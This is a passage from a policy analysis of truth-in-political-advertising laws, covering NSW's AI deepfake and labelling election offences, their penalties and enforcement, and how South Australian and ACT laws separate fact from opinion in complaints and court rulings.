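The January video is a harder case if the campaign leaves it online. Paying a platform to keep showing it after 22 February presumably counts as distributing it during the regulated period. If the video merely stays on an old page, a court would have to decide whether the campaign is still publishing it. The Act defines public display as display in a public place or within view of one, which fits a poster better than a web page. A cautious campaign would take the video down before the writ is issued.

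The leaflet is still the simplest way to avoid both offences. The general law the petitioners want would apply to the leaflet, the actor and the labelled nurse as well as the deepfake.

### Penalties and enforcement

Under section 189A, the maximum penalty for an individual is 60 penalty units, six months in prison, or both. A penalty unit, the sum NSW law uses to set fines, is currently $110, so the maximum fine is $6,600. For a corporation or other body, the maximum fine is 300 units ($33,000). Under section 189B, the maximum fine is 20 units ($2,200) for an individual and 100 units ($11,000) for a body, and an individual can again go to prison for up to six months.

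Parliament set these amounts to match other offences in the same part of the Act. The deepfake offence has the same maximum penalties as section 183, which covers material that misleads people in casting their votes, and the labelling offence matches the rule that electoral material must show the name and address of the person who authorised it. The fines are modest for a large party. The federal government's 2024 bill, which lapsed without debate, would have allowed penalties of up to $330,000 for breaching its deepfake provisions, ten times the highest fine in NSW.

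Starting a prosecution for either offence requires the consent of the NSW Electoral Commission. The same rule applies to every offence in the Act, and it prevents a candidate from prosecuting a rival during the campaign merely for publicity. The commission has three members: a former judge who chairs it, the Electoral Commissioner, and a person with financial or audit skills. The Act requires the commission to operate without unfair bias, and the minister cannot direct it.

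The consent requirement also means the commission would have to decide whether to pursue the teapot video, which fits the words of section 189A but deceives nobody. Whichever way it decided, one side could accuse it of favouring the other. Under the narrow law, the commission would not have to rule on whether a party's tax claims are true, but it could still be drawn into political disputes.

A prosecution will rarely help voters in time. The NSW Electoral Commission's *Prosecutions and other litigation in 2018* (2019) describes complaints the commission received in late September 2017 about anonymous and offensive material in the Georges River local election. The resulting court case did not end until 2018. A regulated period of about 20 days is too short for such a case, so a conviction over a deepfake would almost certainly come after the new parliament had met.

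The commission can act faster by applying to the Supreme Court for an injunction or another order to make someone comply with the Electoral Act. A judge could then order a campaign, before polling day, to stop distributing a deepfake. The commission would first have to find out who published it and gather enough evidence to persuade the court. Neither section 189A nor section 189B gives the commission the power to order a removal or correction itself.

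Clear advice before the campaign could prevent some of these disputes. The March amendments require the commission to promote public awareness of electoral matters, which was previously optional. As part of that work, it could explain what counts as a "significant" alteration or an adequate label. Campaigners need to know this before they make their advertisements, and many will make them well before the writ is issued.

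The offences also apply at state by-elections, each of which has its own regulated period. For the general election, no one can break either rule until the writ is issued. When Aitchison cited the offences in November as a reason to hold off on a general law, NSW had not yet used them in a statewide campaign.

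## The case against a general ban

Jenny Aitchison's other reason for holding off on a general law was an inquiry that had ended two years earlier. After the 2023 state election, the NSW electoral matters committee considered whether a truth in political advertising law would improve the integrity of state elections. The NSW Liberal Party's *Submission 31* reproduces the terms of reference, which include this question. The committee identified practical challenges and did not recommend a law.

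Some of the best descriptions of those challenges come from people who campaigned for years under South Australia's law and would keep it.

### The 2024 inquiry

Dominic Ofner, the general secretary of NSW Labor, doubted that a truth law was the solution when he appeared as the first witness before the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters on 12 April 2024. Cate Faehrmann of the Greens had asked him about a by-election leaflet that she said looked "very much like a Greens flyer" but carried a Liberal authorisation. Ofner did not know the leaflet, but he said people at state level "should not rush to implement or introduce" a truth law (NSW Parliament, *Report on Proceedings Before Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters*, 2024).

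Ofner was probably right about the leaflet, since a ban on false statements of fact does not obviously apply to a choice of colours and layout. But he also ran the kind of campaigns that a truth law would restrict, so he had an interest in the outcome of the debate.

NSW Parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters held its second hearing on 17 May. It heard from the constitutional scholar Anne Twomey, the Liberal Party's state director, the state's anti-corruption commission and the acting Electoral Commissioner, according to the parliamentary transcript. The committee tabled its report on 31 October. It made 26 recommendations and five findings, according to the committee's *Committee makes recommendations to improve NSW state elections* (2024).

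Two of the recommendations addressed related problems. The committee asked the government to consider strengthening the NSW Electoral Commission's capacity to act against misinformation "about electoral processes", such as a false claim about where or how to vote, and to consider higher penalties for electoral material that breaks the existing rules.

The NSW Government's *Government response* accepted the recommendations on both penalties and misinformation. The government promised a bill on penalties. For misinformation, it cited the education programs that the commission could already run and said it would "continue to support the use of appropriate measures". The response takes no position on a general truth law because it deals only with the recommendations.

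The committee's distinction between claims about electoral processes and other political claims is defensible. The commission chooses the polling places, so it can correct a false address within minutes and without taking sides. It has no comparable knowledge of hospital budgets or tax policy.

### Fact, forecast and opinion

Ng's *Truth in Political Advertising Laws* summarises interviews with politicians who had worked under South Australia's law. One of them, John Rau, the state's attorney-general from 2010 to 2018, compared truthful political advertising to world peace, because few people argue against it, "but after that, it gets complicated".

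Rau accepted that some claims are easy to check. If an advertisement says that a candidate used certain words, there is either a record of them or there isn't. People may then argue about what the candidate meant, and he said many political claims cannot be proved that way at all.

Suppose an advertisement says that a government "cut hospital funding". Spending may have risen in dollars but fallen after inflation, or risen overall but fallen for each patient. An official ruling on the advertisement must first choose a measure, and that choice may decide the result. Economists and health experts could study the question for weeks and still disagree. A prediction such as "Waiting times will double if they win" is even harder to judge, because nobody can check it until after the election.

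Supporters reply that a truth law does not restrict forecasts or opinions. Jay Weatherill, the Labor premier of South Australia from 2011 to 2018, told Ng that an opinion can be wildly exaggerated without being a false statement of fact, and he thought it was right to limit the law to statements of fact.

This deals with the forecast but not the claim about a hospital cut, which is worded as a fact but depends on a judgment. It also gives campaigners a way around the law. If "they plan a new tax" is legally risky, a party can write "you can't trust them not to tax you" instead, and many readers will take the same message from it.

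### The commission's other job

A truth law needs a regulator, and the obvious candidate in NSW is the NSW Electoral Commission, which also counts the votes. In its February submission to the inquiry, *Administration of the 2023 NSW State election and other matters* (2024), the commission warned of risks in taking on that role. It later addressed its neutrality and the possibility of perceived bias in written answers that NSW Parliament published.

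Close results make this a serious worry. Ofner told the committee that slow counting in 2023 affected when people knew whether the government had a majority. The losing side has to trust the people counting the votes if it is to accept a result like that. If the commission had ruled against one party's main advertisement a week earlier, some of that party's supporters would already believe the officials were against them when counting began.

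Officials can also check a disputed vote count by counting the ballot papers again while the parties' scrutineers watch, but they have no equivalent way to check a disputed ruling that the word "cut" was misleading.

Electoral commissions' capacity is a further problem. Weatherill said South Australia's commissioners have to rule on energy, health or economic policy, where they may have little expertise, while also trying to run an election. Mike Rann, his Labor predecessor, recalled a commissioner saying that enforcing the truth rules dominated much of the work during a campaign. In NSW, the committee's deputy chair, Robert Borsak, called the commission's computer systems "decrepit" when describing a former commissioner's evidence.

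Weatherill nevertheless believed that the law had, if anything, improved the South Australian commission's reputation, because people value what keeps elections fair. Rann had no particular concerns about the commission's impartiality and said the complaints came from both sides. Both men won elections under the law, and neither offered a measure of public trust, but their views show that leaders subject to the commission's rulings could still respect it.

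Supporters can add that the NSW commission already reviews some campaign material. Parties have to register the material they hand out on election day, and the government has accepted a recommendation to extend that rule to early voting. The commission supported the extension in principle but said the extra checking would need more resources. Checking whether tax claims are true would need much greater resources than that.

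### Complaints as campaign weapons

Ofner's main objection was that if the commission dismisses a complaint, the party that ran the advertisement can claim that the independent umpire has endorsed it as accurate.

If a party makes a claim about a rival's tax plans, the commission might dismiss the rival's complaint because the claim is a prediction, and therefore outside the law, without considering whether it is likely to come true. The party could still print "Commission throws out complaint" on its next leaflet. The rival would then be worse off for having complained, and voters would have more reason to believe the claim than if there had been no law.

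Complaints that succeed can mislead voters too. Weatherill told Ng that a party caught in "a pretty big fib" would look for a trivial mistake by its opponent and complain about it. If both complaints succeeded, the party could say that both sides were equally bad. He thought the system gave a minor technical error much the same publicity as a major lie on a central issue.

The American state of Ohio had a harsher law, which made some false campaign statements a crime. In a well-known case from 2010, an anti-abortion group, the Susan B. Anthony List, planned billboards accusing the congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. He had voted for President Obama's health insurance law, and the two sides disagreed about whether it would pay for abortions. Driehaus complained to the state's elections commission, and the billboard company refused to run the advertisement after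 his lawyer threatened legal action.

A panel of the commission found enough evidence for the case to continue, but Driehaus lost his seat and withdrew the complaint, so the commission never decided whether the claim was false. A federal appeals court struck down the Ohio law in 2016 and criticised it for, among other things, letting complainants gain a campaign advantage without proving their complaints. American courts protect political speech more strongly than Australian courts do, but that criticism does not depend on the American constitution.

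Supporters treat this as a fault in the design. Weatherill wanted the commissioner to be able to make no finding on a trivial error, and he thought a robust process could dispose of vexatious complaints quickly. Rann was not aware of parties lodging multiple complaints.

Weatherill's proposal is sensible, but South Australia's law already applies only to statements that are misleading "to a material extent". If that wording still allowed trivial findings, careful drafting alone will not be enough. A dismissed complaint is easier to deal with, because a commission can publish its reasons and state that it has not endorsed the advertisement, although voters may not read those reasons.

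### Rulings that come too late

Weatherill also recalled a complaint that Labor lodged perhaps two months before the election about its opponents' claims on electricity prices. The commissioner found the claims false and misleading one day before the vote, and Labor's opponents ignored the finding.

He blamed the delay mostly on the other side, which kept supplying more information and demanding natural justice, the right to a fair hearing before an official makes an adverse decision. The commissioner seemed to have no way to end the exchange. This is one side's memory of a campaign dispute, but a party that expects to lose a ruling would have an incentive to delay it in any jurisdiction.

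With a two-day deadline, an official might order a party to withdraw a true claim because the evidence for it arrived on the third day. The party could perhaps win in court, but only after the election. A slower process would give lies more time to spread, so legislators have to decide which mistake they would rather risk.

Rann replied that timely retractions "have certainly happened" in South Australia, often with an apology, because both sides want to get back to campaigning. He thought the law had its main effect earlier, when advertising agencies pitch ideas and somebody mentions the Electoral Act. If he is right, a law can improve advertisements that never reach the commission. Weatherill's electricity case suggests that it does less to deter a party that has already decided to take the risk.

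### The effect on honest speech

Sceptics can read Rann's account of those meetings differently. People who drop a claim because it might not get past the commission may be dropping a lie or something true that they cannot prove quickly.

Weatherill said that Labor handled the risk by having the party secretariat withhold approval of election material until it had a brief of evidence to support each claim. A large party has the staff to do this, but an independent with a few volunteers may not, and might leave out a true statement about a local developer because the only source is a council employee who refuses to be named. A law that applies equally to everyone could therefore restrain small campaigns more than large ones, although the crossbenchers, who have the most to lose from this, are the ones asking for the law.

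Both former premiers rejected the objection. Rann said the law had no effect on free speech and that those who claim otherwise want a licence to lie. Weatherill said, more carefully, that a campaigner who cannot justify a statement factually should not be making it anyway. That rule is reasonable for a party with a research office, but applied strictly, it would also have kept many true accusations out of politics until someone found documents to support them.

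Civil-liberties groups disagree about laws against false political advertising. In the Ohio case, the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported the anti-abortion group's right to put up its billboards, arguing that government should not decide what political speech is true or false. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties, in its submission to the 2024 inquiry, supported a truth law for state elections. It said misleading advertising erodes trust in democratic processes and leaves people less informed. The state's main civil-liberties body therefore sides with the petitioners, which weakens any suggestion that concern for free speech naturally leads people to oppose a law.

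### Leaving it to voters and rivals

The oldest objection is that public argument already deals with political lies. A rival can deny a false claim, reporters can check it, and voters can punish whoever made it. The American judge Louis Brandeis wrote in a 1927 Supreme Court opinion that the usual answer to falsehood is "more speech, not enforced silence".

Weatherill gave this view some support. He did not think parties published an enormous amount of false material, because the media would hold them to account. Public argument also avoids most of the difficulties above. No official has to choose how to measure hospital funding, nobody can claim official endorsement, and any mistaken fact-check comes from a newspaper rather than the body that counts the votes.

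But Brandeis was writing only about cases where there is time to expose the falsehood through discussion, and a leaflet that arrives two days before the vote allows very little. Weatherill pointed out another limit, that when each side merely contradicts the other, "nobody knows where the truth lies". Voters can then learn more from an independent authority's finding than from another denial.

In his interview, Rau called it "a very big assumption" that voters are interested and alert, which is a problem for both sides of the debate. A voter who pays little attention may see the false advertisement and miss the rival's reply, but may just as easily miss the commission's ruling. For that voter, the useful part of a truth law would be whatever stops the advertisement from appearing, which is also the part that worries people concerned about honest speech.

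### The Coalition's position

The Point reported that the Coalition did not commit during the November debate to introducing a law. The Coalition's record suggests this is more likely because it has not seen a version it trusts than because it rejects the whole idea.

Donald Page's 2007 bill came from the Coalition side. In the ACT, the Liberal leader Alistair Coe supported the truth law in August 2020, saying that being a victim of fake social media posts had shown him the need for it. He wanted "a level of accountability when something demonstrably false is disseminated" but cautioned about how people might use the offence (ACT Legislative Assembly, 2020). The ACT Liberals' position does not bind their NSW colleagues, but it shows that a Liberal opposition can accept a general ban.

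More recently, the NSW opposition tried and failed to add a defence of truth or fair comment to the AI offences, which suggests it worried that even a narrow law could restrict honest criticism. It would presumably want at least as much protection in a general law.

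## How the South Australian and ACT laws separate fact from opinion, and who decides

The South Australian and ACT offences do not cover opinion. An advertisement breaks either law only if it makes a factual claim that is inaccurate and misleading to a material extent. The two laws use almost the same wording, and South Australian judges have applied this wording to real advertisements. Their rulings are a better guide to whether fact can be separated from opinion than arguments about the nature of truth.

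### The elements of section 113

Section 113 of South Australia's *Electoral Act 1985* (2010) makes it an offence to authorise, cause or permit the publication of an electoral advertisement if it makes a claim "purporting to be a statement of fact" and the claim is both inaccurate and misleading "to a material extent". A prosecutor must prove each of these elements, but not that the advertiser knew the claim was wrong or meant to deceive anyone.

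The Electoral Commission of South Australia (ECSA) explains that an electoral advertisement is one containing "any matter calculated to affect the result of an election". It can be a television spot, a poster, a leaflet or a social media post. Informal political discussion is not advertising, so a candidate who makes a false claim while arguing with a voter in the street does not break section 113. The Point's *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws* (2026) describes the law as covering only officially authorised advertisements. That is slightly too narrow. The section also covers anyone who "causes or permits" publication, so a campaigner should not be able to avoid the law by leaving the authorisation off a leaflet.

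Because of the word "purporting", the test depends on how a claim is presented. "Hospital funding fell by 5% last year" is presented as a fact whether or not the figure is right, unlike "This government has no heart".

To break the law, a factual claim must be both inaccurate and misleading. Courts have treated "inaccurate" as meaning incorrect, and "misleading" as meaning likely to lead somebody into an error of thought or judgement. An advertiser who says ten nurses left a hospital, without adding that twenty joined, may therefore mislead readers without breaking the law, because the number is correct. The Australia Institute's *Recommendation to amend the Electoral Act 2004 (Tas)* would close this gap in Tasmania by covering factual statements that are "misleading or deceptive", so an accurate half-truth could be an offence. That would bring the law closer to the rule for businesses, but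 the decision-maker would have to settle many more arguments about emphasis and context.

The phrase "to a material extent" excludes trivial errors, but its exact meaning is less settled. In a 1992 immigration case, the Federal Court said that a false detail is material if it is significant and not merely trivial. In *Featherston v Tully (No 2)* (2002), Justice Bleby of the South Australian Supreme Court seemed to set a much higher threshold. He linked the phrase to whether electors had a fair and free opportunity to choose the candidate most of them preferred, and few single leaflets could deprive them of that opportunity.

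After a by-election in 2009, South Australia's Electoral Commissioner recommended removing the phrase "to a material extent" from section 113. The commissioner found it a burden and a distraction to have to prove that an advertisement would affect the result. But in *King v Electoral Commission* (1998), the court had found that an advertisement broke section 113 even though it did not affect the result, so "material" is probably better read as "significant". Parliament kept the phrase. South Australia's *Electoral (Miscellaneous) Amendment Act 2024* added a separate deepfake ban and did not amend section 113.

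### How a complaint proceeds in South Australia

An elector can complain to ECSA about an advertisement but has to identify what is misleading and supply the evidence. The commission has little capacity to investigate for itself. After the 2018 election, it reported that it could not properly assess 14 of 38 complaints because the complainants had not given it enough information. Asking them for more takes time, which may be short during a campaign.

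Once the commission has enough evidence, it refers the complaint to the Crown Solicitor's Office, where the Solicitor-General and senior solicitors can advise on whether the advertisement breaks the law, but the commissioner decides. If satisfied that there is a breach, the commissioner can ask the advertiser to withdraw the advertisement, publish a retraction in specified words, or both. Parliament added this power in 1997, twelve years after it created the offence.

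An advertiser can refuse the commissioner's request for a retraction. Jay Weatherill, the former Labor premier, told Ng that Labor's opponents had "thumbed their noses" at findings against them and published no retraction. He thought the commissioner should be able to enforce a request in court, but added that if this power already existed, it was too hard to use.

The commissioner can ask the Supreme Court to order a withdrawal or a retraction, but the court must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the advertisement breaks section 113. This is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, and it is hard for a commission to meet in the last week of a campaign. Only the commissioner can seek the order, so a rival candidate cannot apply. The Act also excludes electoral advertising from the court's general power to grant injunctions for breaches of electoral law.

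Even a willing advertiser may have trouble correcting a claim made late in a campaign. The commission noted in 2014 that election advertising on radio and television had to stop at the end of the Wednesday before polling day. A party that aired a false advertisement that Wednesday could not lawfully broadcast a retraction on Thursday.

The authorities can also prosecute. The maximum fines, according to ECSA, are $5,000 for an individual and $25,000 for a corporate body. A court must consider how the advertiser responded to any request from the commissioner. Printers and others who had no part in the content may have a defence, as under the NSW AI offences. Mike Rann, Weatherill's predecessor, doubted that the current fines would deter interest groups with billionaire backers. The NSW labelling offence carries a prison term, but section 113 and the ACT's equivalent, section 297A, do not.

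The winner can, in principle, lose the seat because of a false advertisement. A candidate or qualified voter can petition the Supreme Court, sitting as the Court of Disputed Returns, within 40 days of the return of the writ, which formally ends the election. If the court finds, on the balance of probabilities, that misleading advertising affected the result, it can declare the election void and order a new one, and its decision cannot be appealed.

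A lie's effect on the result is very hard to prove. Weatherill gave the example of a candidate who loses by 150 votes in an electorate of about 20,000 voters. The petitioner would need to show that at least 76 people had switched sides because of the lie, even though the ballot is secret. He suggested making the liar prove that the lie had not changed the result. Nobody could easily prove that either, so in a close seat his rule might overturn the result over a minor leaflet.

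### The ACT's version

The ACT copied South Australia's central phrases into section 297A, which took effect on 1 July 2021. The section's text in ACT Parliamentary Counsel's *Electoral Act 1992* (2026) matches, word for word, the clause a member moved in August 2020, as recorded in ACT Hansard (2020). The two laws differ mainly in what happens after somebody complains.

Any person or organisation can complain in writing, according to the ACT Electoral Commission's *Misleading electoral advertising*. The complaint must identify the disputed claim and include detailed evidence. The commission then checks whether the advertisement contains electoral matter, whether the claim is presented as fact, and whether it is inaccurate and misleading to a material extent.

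The ACT commissioner must by law investigate a complaint or refer it to the appropriate authority, unless there are reasonable grounds to think it is frivolous or vexatious, so the commissioner can reject some tactical complaints at the start. For other complaints, the commissioner may question both sides and, in complex cases, get outside advice. The commission warns that this may take some time, even during an election.

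If the complaint fails, the commissioner writes to both sides and takes no further action. If it succeeds, the commissioner can ask the advertiser to stop distributing the advertisement, publish a retraction, or both. The request can specify what the retraction says and where it appears, such as in the newspaper that ran the advertisement. The commissioner can also go directly to the Supreme Court or refer the case to the Director of Public Prosecutions.

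| | South Australia | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Who can commit the offence | Anyone who authorises, causes or permits publication | Anyone who disseminates the advertisement or authorises its dissemination |
| Maximum fine | $5,000 for an individual, $25,000 for a corporate body | $8,000 for an individual, $40,500 for a corporation |
| Who can ask a court to stop the advertisement | The commissioner | The commissioner and, it appears, a candidate |
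| Proof needed for that order | Beyond reasonable doubt | The court must be "satisfied", with no higher standard stated |
| Who can challenge the election | A candidate or voter | A candidate, a voter or the commissioner |
| When a court can void the election | The advertising affected the result | The breach affected the result or was likely to, and voiding the election is just |
| Deadline for a challenge | 40 days after the return of the writ | 40 days after the declaration of the result |

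The differences over court orders matter most during a campaign. Section 297A mentions only the commissioner, but a separate ACT provision lets candidates seek an injunction against any breach of the Electoral Act that relates to their election. If a court applied that provision to misleading advertisements, a candidate would not have to wait for the commissioner. However, the candidate would have to pay for lawyers and might have to promise to compensate the other side if the injunction turned out to be wrong. ACT law exempts the commissioner, but not candidates, from giving that promise.

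### How the line has worked in real disputes

South Australian judges have borrowed from defamation law to separate fact from opinion. In the defamation case *Channel Seven Adelaide v Manock* (2007), the High Court explained that people can more easily recognise a statement as opinion if they can identify the facts behind it. They can then judge whether the conclusion follows. An assertion with no visible basis is more likely to count as a statement of fact. Adding "we believe" to a false allegation does not by itself make it an opinion.

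Justice Vanstone applied this reasoning in *Hanna v Sibbons* (2010). Labor had distributed leaflets that called a rival candidate, Kris Hanna, "soft on crime" and quoted excerpts from his speeches in parliament. In one excerpt, he opposed longer prison terms for violent offenders. Hanna argued that the leaflets were misleading because his objection to the law was that it would do little to reduce crime. The judge found that he was really disputing Labor's conclusion. The leaflets gave an opinion based on speeches he had made, and readers could check the official record for the context. His challenge to the election result failed.

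The ruling is generous to advertisers, since very few people who find a leaflet in their letterbox will read a parliamentary speech. But if the judge had ruled the other way, officials would have had to decide how much context every quotation needs, and whether opposing a longer sentence is soft on crime, which voters can reasonably disagree about.

Labor lost an earlier case over its use of an opponent's words. In *Cameron v Becker* (1995), the Supreme Court considered a Labor television advertisement claiming the Liberals had said that any school with fewer than 300 students "will be subject to closure". The advertisement added that the state had 363 such schools. Rob Lucas, a Liberal spokesman, had actually said in a radio interview that a small number of very small schools might close, that the party would certainly not close 200, and that it was not looking at schools with 300 students.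 Justice Olsson called the advertisement a "gross distortion" of the interview. The court also rejected a constitutional challenge to section 113.

The school advertisement was about the future, but it was not exempt as a prediction, because it claimed to report what the Liberals had said. The judges could compare that claim with the interview. Labor could probably have lawfully quoted Lucas accurately and then said that parents at small schools should worry, much as the Hanna leaflets quoted a politician and drew a harsh conclusion.

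*King v Electoral Commission* is a less obvious case. During the 1997 state election, an advertisement in *The Advertiser* newspaper told readers that a vote for Labor or, "thanks to preferences", for an independent or a Democrat would give them Mike Rann as premier. In Australia's preferential system, voters rank the candidates, and a vote for a losing candidate passes to the voter's next choice. Justice Prior found the advertisement incorrect and misleading because it implied that preferences flow to Labor automatically, when each voter decides where they go. He did not void the election because the advertisement had not affected the result and was not likely to.

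Justice Prior treated that advertisement as a claim about how the voting system works, which he could check against electoral law. A more lenient judge might have read it as an ordinary warning about a likely outcome. Prior's reading is convincing, but the case shows that a court may have to choose between two reasonable interpretations of an advertisement before it can test either one.

The commissioner has made similar decisions without going to court. In April 2021, Liberal flyers warned that "dozens of properties will need to be demolished" under "Labor's plan to extend the O-Bahn", a busway in Adelaide. Commissioner Mick Sherry found the flyers misleading and inaccurate to a material extent and asked the party to issue corrections. There was no evidence that Labor had such a plan, although the warning about demolition had some basis, because a government department had reported that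 an extension would destroy too many homes and trees.

Labor's leader, Peter Malinauskas, had to correct a claim of his own a few months later. On 17 May 2021, he shared a news article on Facebook and wrote that the Liberal government was "secretly planning to cut even more doctors and nurses at our hospitals". At the commissioner's request, he posted a retraction on 6 July saying that the statement was incorrect and that his office did not have enough evidence for it. He could have criticised the government's record on hospitals as harshly as he liked, but saying that it was "secretly planning" cuts was a claim of fact.

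These decisions suggest that an advertiser may predict what a rival will do, but may not invent a plan, promise or quotation to support the prediction. In its report on the 2010 election, ECSA similarly said that section 113 does not cover statements of intention or opinion, or broad claims about past success and failure.

### One claim about hospital funding

Suppose Party X's published policy is to raise hospital funding by 4% a year, with inflation at 3%. Two years ago it voted against a bill to give hospitals an extra $200 million. A rival wants voters to believe that Party X will cut hospital funding. The results below are predictions based on the South Australian decisions, and a court could disagree with any of them.

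| Wording of the rival's advertisement | Probable result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Party X has announced that it will cut hospital funding" | Breach | It made no such announcement |
| "Party X's secret plan to cut hospital funding will close wards" | Breach, unless the rival has evidence of a plan | The forecast relies on an alleged present fact |
| "Party X voted against $200 million for hospitals. It will cut funding" | No breach | The vote is on record, and readers can judge the conclusion |
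| "Party X voted against $500 million for hospitals. It will cut funding" | Breach | The figure is wrong by a significant amount |
| "Party X voted against $201 million for hospitals. It will cut funding" | No breach | The error is trivial |
| "You can't trust Party X with our hospitals" | No breach | This is an opinion |
| "Party X will cut hospital funding" | Uncertain, but probably no breach | It reads as a prediction but gives no basis |

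The shortest version is the hardest to judge. Most voters know that parties make gloomy predictions about each other, and the sentence does not mention a plan or an announcement. But *Manock* supports treating a bare assertion as a fact, and some readers would take "will cut" to mean that Party X has a policy of doing so. The rival could avoid most of the risk by mentioning the vote in parliament. Voters would then learn why the rival expects a cut, although many would still misunderstand Party X's policy.

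The word "cut" would again be hard to judge if Party X planned to raise funding by 2%, less than inflation. The law does not specify whether to measure funding in dollars or buying power. But a statement must be both inaccurate and misleading to breach the law, so a commissioner should be slow to find a breach when one common measure supports the statement.

The line between fact and opinion is clear enough in many advertisements, especially those that misquote an opponent or invent a policy. It is much less clear in short claims that leave out what they are based on or how they are measured. Campaigns often use such claims because they fit on a poster.

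### Who should decide

In both South Australia and the ACT, a commissioner can ask for a correction and a court can order one. NSW could copy this arrangement or give the commissioner's role to someone else.

Every state already has an electoral commissioner, who is legally independent of the government and experienced in dealing with parties. Rann told Ng that the commissioner was the best person for the job, and Weatherill was unsure who else could do it. The cost need not be high. Browne wrote in The New Daily that South Australia needs only a handful of staff to administer the law.

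Commissioners are not always fast, however. Malinauskas retracted his post seven weeks after publishing it, which is longer than an election campaign, though the lack of an imminent state election may have reduced the urgency. Legal advice also adds a step. In South Australia, it comes from the Crown Solicitor's Office, whose lawyers also act for the government. There is no evidence that this has affected a decision, but an opposition party that lost a ruling could complain about it. Independent lawyers on call during the campaign would be safer for NSW.

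The greater danger is that a ruling could make a party's supporters distrust the people who count their votes. The division of powers reduces this danger somewhat, because the commissioner can only ask for a correction and cannot silence a party alone. A party that disagrees can refuse and wait to see whether the commissioner goes to court.

Someone whose complaint fails has fewer options, and so does a party that complies and only later wants to clear its name. The ACT law first applied to a general election in 2024, and several people interviewed for Ng's *Truth in Political Advertising in the ACT* were frustrated that they could not challenge or appeal the commission's determinations. A full right of appeal would be fairer, but it would also give parties another way to delay a retraction.

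Courts are the most independent option, and relying on them alone would keep the commission out of the dispute. Judges are used to separating fact from opinion, and they give reasons that other campaigners can follow. But Rann thought that if a court oversaw the process, "the election would be over and lost" before it finished. The petitions in *King* and *Hanna* support his view, because a petition can only dispute a result after the election. An urgent injunction could be much faster, and is easier to get under the ACT's rules than under South Australia's, but it would still favour campaigns that can afford lawyers.

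A separate panel would protect the commission's reputation and keep the first decision out of court. It could include a retired judge and people who understand budgets or health policy, which would answer Weatherill's concern about commissioners ruling on subjects they do not know. Zali Steggall's federal bill takes a similar approach.

How well a panel worked would depend largely on who chose its members. Ohio's elections commission had three Democrats, three Republicans and one member from neither party, so the unaffiliated member could decide the most partisan disputes. In NSW, letting the premier alone appoint members would invite suspicion, while requiring the opposition leader's agreement could leave seats empty. A panel would also have little to do for most of the four years between elections, then need to work at full speed as soon as the campaign began. Parliament could deal with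 that by appointing part-time members well before each election and lending them staff.

An advertising industry body could be quick and cheap, and would pose no risk to the commission. New Zealand's Advertising Standards Authority, which the industry funds, hears complaints about political advertisements. Its Australian counterpart, Ad Standards, does not judge whether political advertisements are true. An industry body relies on media companies to stop running an advertisement it has ruled against. This works reasonably well for television and newspapers, but a party could keep putting the same claim in letterboxes. Media companies also earn money from the parties' advertising, so they are not completely impartial.

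NSW would probably do best with a small independent panel that makes the first decision and a court that can compel compliance. The electoral commission could receive complaints and pass them on without ruling on them. This would cost more than giving the commissioner the whole job, and it would work only if Parliament set a short deadline and the major parties accepted the panel's members before the campaign. If the parties could not agree on members, it would be more realistic to have the commissioner decide, with outside legal advice and a duty to publish reasons.

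## What has happened where the laws apply

When the NSW petition opened, Bill Browne said in an Australia Institute statement that truth laws had "transformed campaigning" in South Australia by making party directors check every advertisement for accuracy. Opponents expect such a law to overwhelm the electoral commission with complaints and damage public trust in it. South Australia's recent elections and the ACT election of October 2024 provide some evidence on both predictions. The two commissions' figures cover complaints and rulings, not how many misleading advertisements voters saw.

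Much of the other evidence comes from a study that Ng completed in December 2024 for the Susan McKinnon Foundation, now known as McKinnon, which campaigns for truth laws. Ng's *Submission to the Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election* (2025) attaches the full report and summarises its findings on the ACT. The study draws on 34 interviews, most of them about South Australia. The interviewees included five former premiers, five electoral commissioners and eight party directors or secretaries. Ng approached people with relevant experience and asked them to suggest others. This is a good way to find people who know how the law works, but it cannot show how common their opinions are.

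### Complaints and rulings

| Election | Complaints about misleading advertisements | Rulings against advertisers | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 2010 | 63 | 2 | Requests to remove the material |
| South Australia, 2018 | 38 | At least 3 | At least one retraction and one refusal |
| South Australia, 2022 | 122 | 12 | Requests to remove the material |
| South Australia, March 2026 | None reported before polling day | None reported before polling day | None reported |
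| ACT, 2024 | 32 | 1 | Withdrawal and retraction |

The South Australian figures for 2010 and 2022 come from The Point's *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn't everyone else?* (2026), and the 2018 total comes from ECSA. The Point published its article just before the March 2026 vote and had seen no report of a retraction or complaint. But press reports are a poor substitute for an official count, because failed complaints seldom make the news, and 31 of the 32 complaints in the ACT failed.

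The 2018 rulings came very late in the campaign. InDaily's *Marshall doubles down on energy claims as Electoral Commissioner flexes muscles* (2018) reported adverse findings against Labor, the Liberals and the minor party SA Best three days before polling day. Labor used social media to retract a flyer about a "secret Liberal plan" to cut the state's share of GST revenue. The Liberal leader, Steven Marshall, who went on to win the election, had overstated what households would save under his energy plan. According to SBS's *SA parties chided for 'misleading' claims*, he first made the claim in October and chose not to withdraw it, saying his party was still talking to the commission.

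This is probably the electricity dispute that Jay Weatherill, the Labor premier Marshall defeated, described to Ng. News reports date the ruling two days earlier than Weatherill remembered, but they support his account that the Liberals carried on after it.

Marshall's refusal was unusual. Mick Sherry, South Australia's commissioner, told Ng that parties generally comply with his decisions. A party official recalled a refusal based on detailed advice from a King's Counsel (a senior barrister) and considered it unprecedented.

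Most complaints in the ACT failed because the advertisement did not contain a statement of fact, according to the ACT Electoral Commission's *Report on the ACT Legislative Assembly Election 2024*. In a few other cases, the commissioner decided that a factual statement was not inaccurate and misleading. The commission's summary does not show whether campaigners were keeping to opinions and predictions, as critics of these laws say they will, or many complainants expected the law to cover more than it does. The Australia Institute's *2024 ACT election* (2025) asked the commission to publish its reasons when it finds an advertisement misleading and to release more information about complaints. Reasons for rejecting complaints would be at least as useful, since they would show campaigners and voters how the commissioner decides what is allowed.

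Ng concluded that the ACT had very few complaints compared with South Australia, but wrote this before the ACT commission published its total. Both jurisdictions had roughly one complaint for every 10,000 voters, based on enrolments of 321,721 in the ACT in 2024 and about 1.27 million in South Australia in 2022.

Few of the ACT complaints seem to have come from the main parties. The Liberals told Ng they had made one, Independents for Canberra said two, and Labor and the Greens said none. If they remembered correctly, other people made the remaining 29.

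### How long a ruling takes

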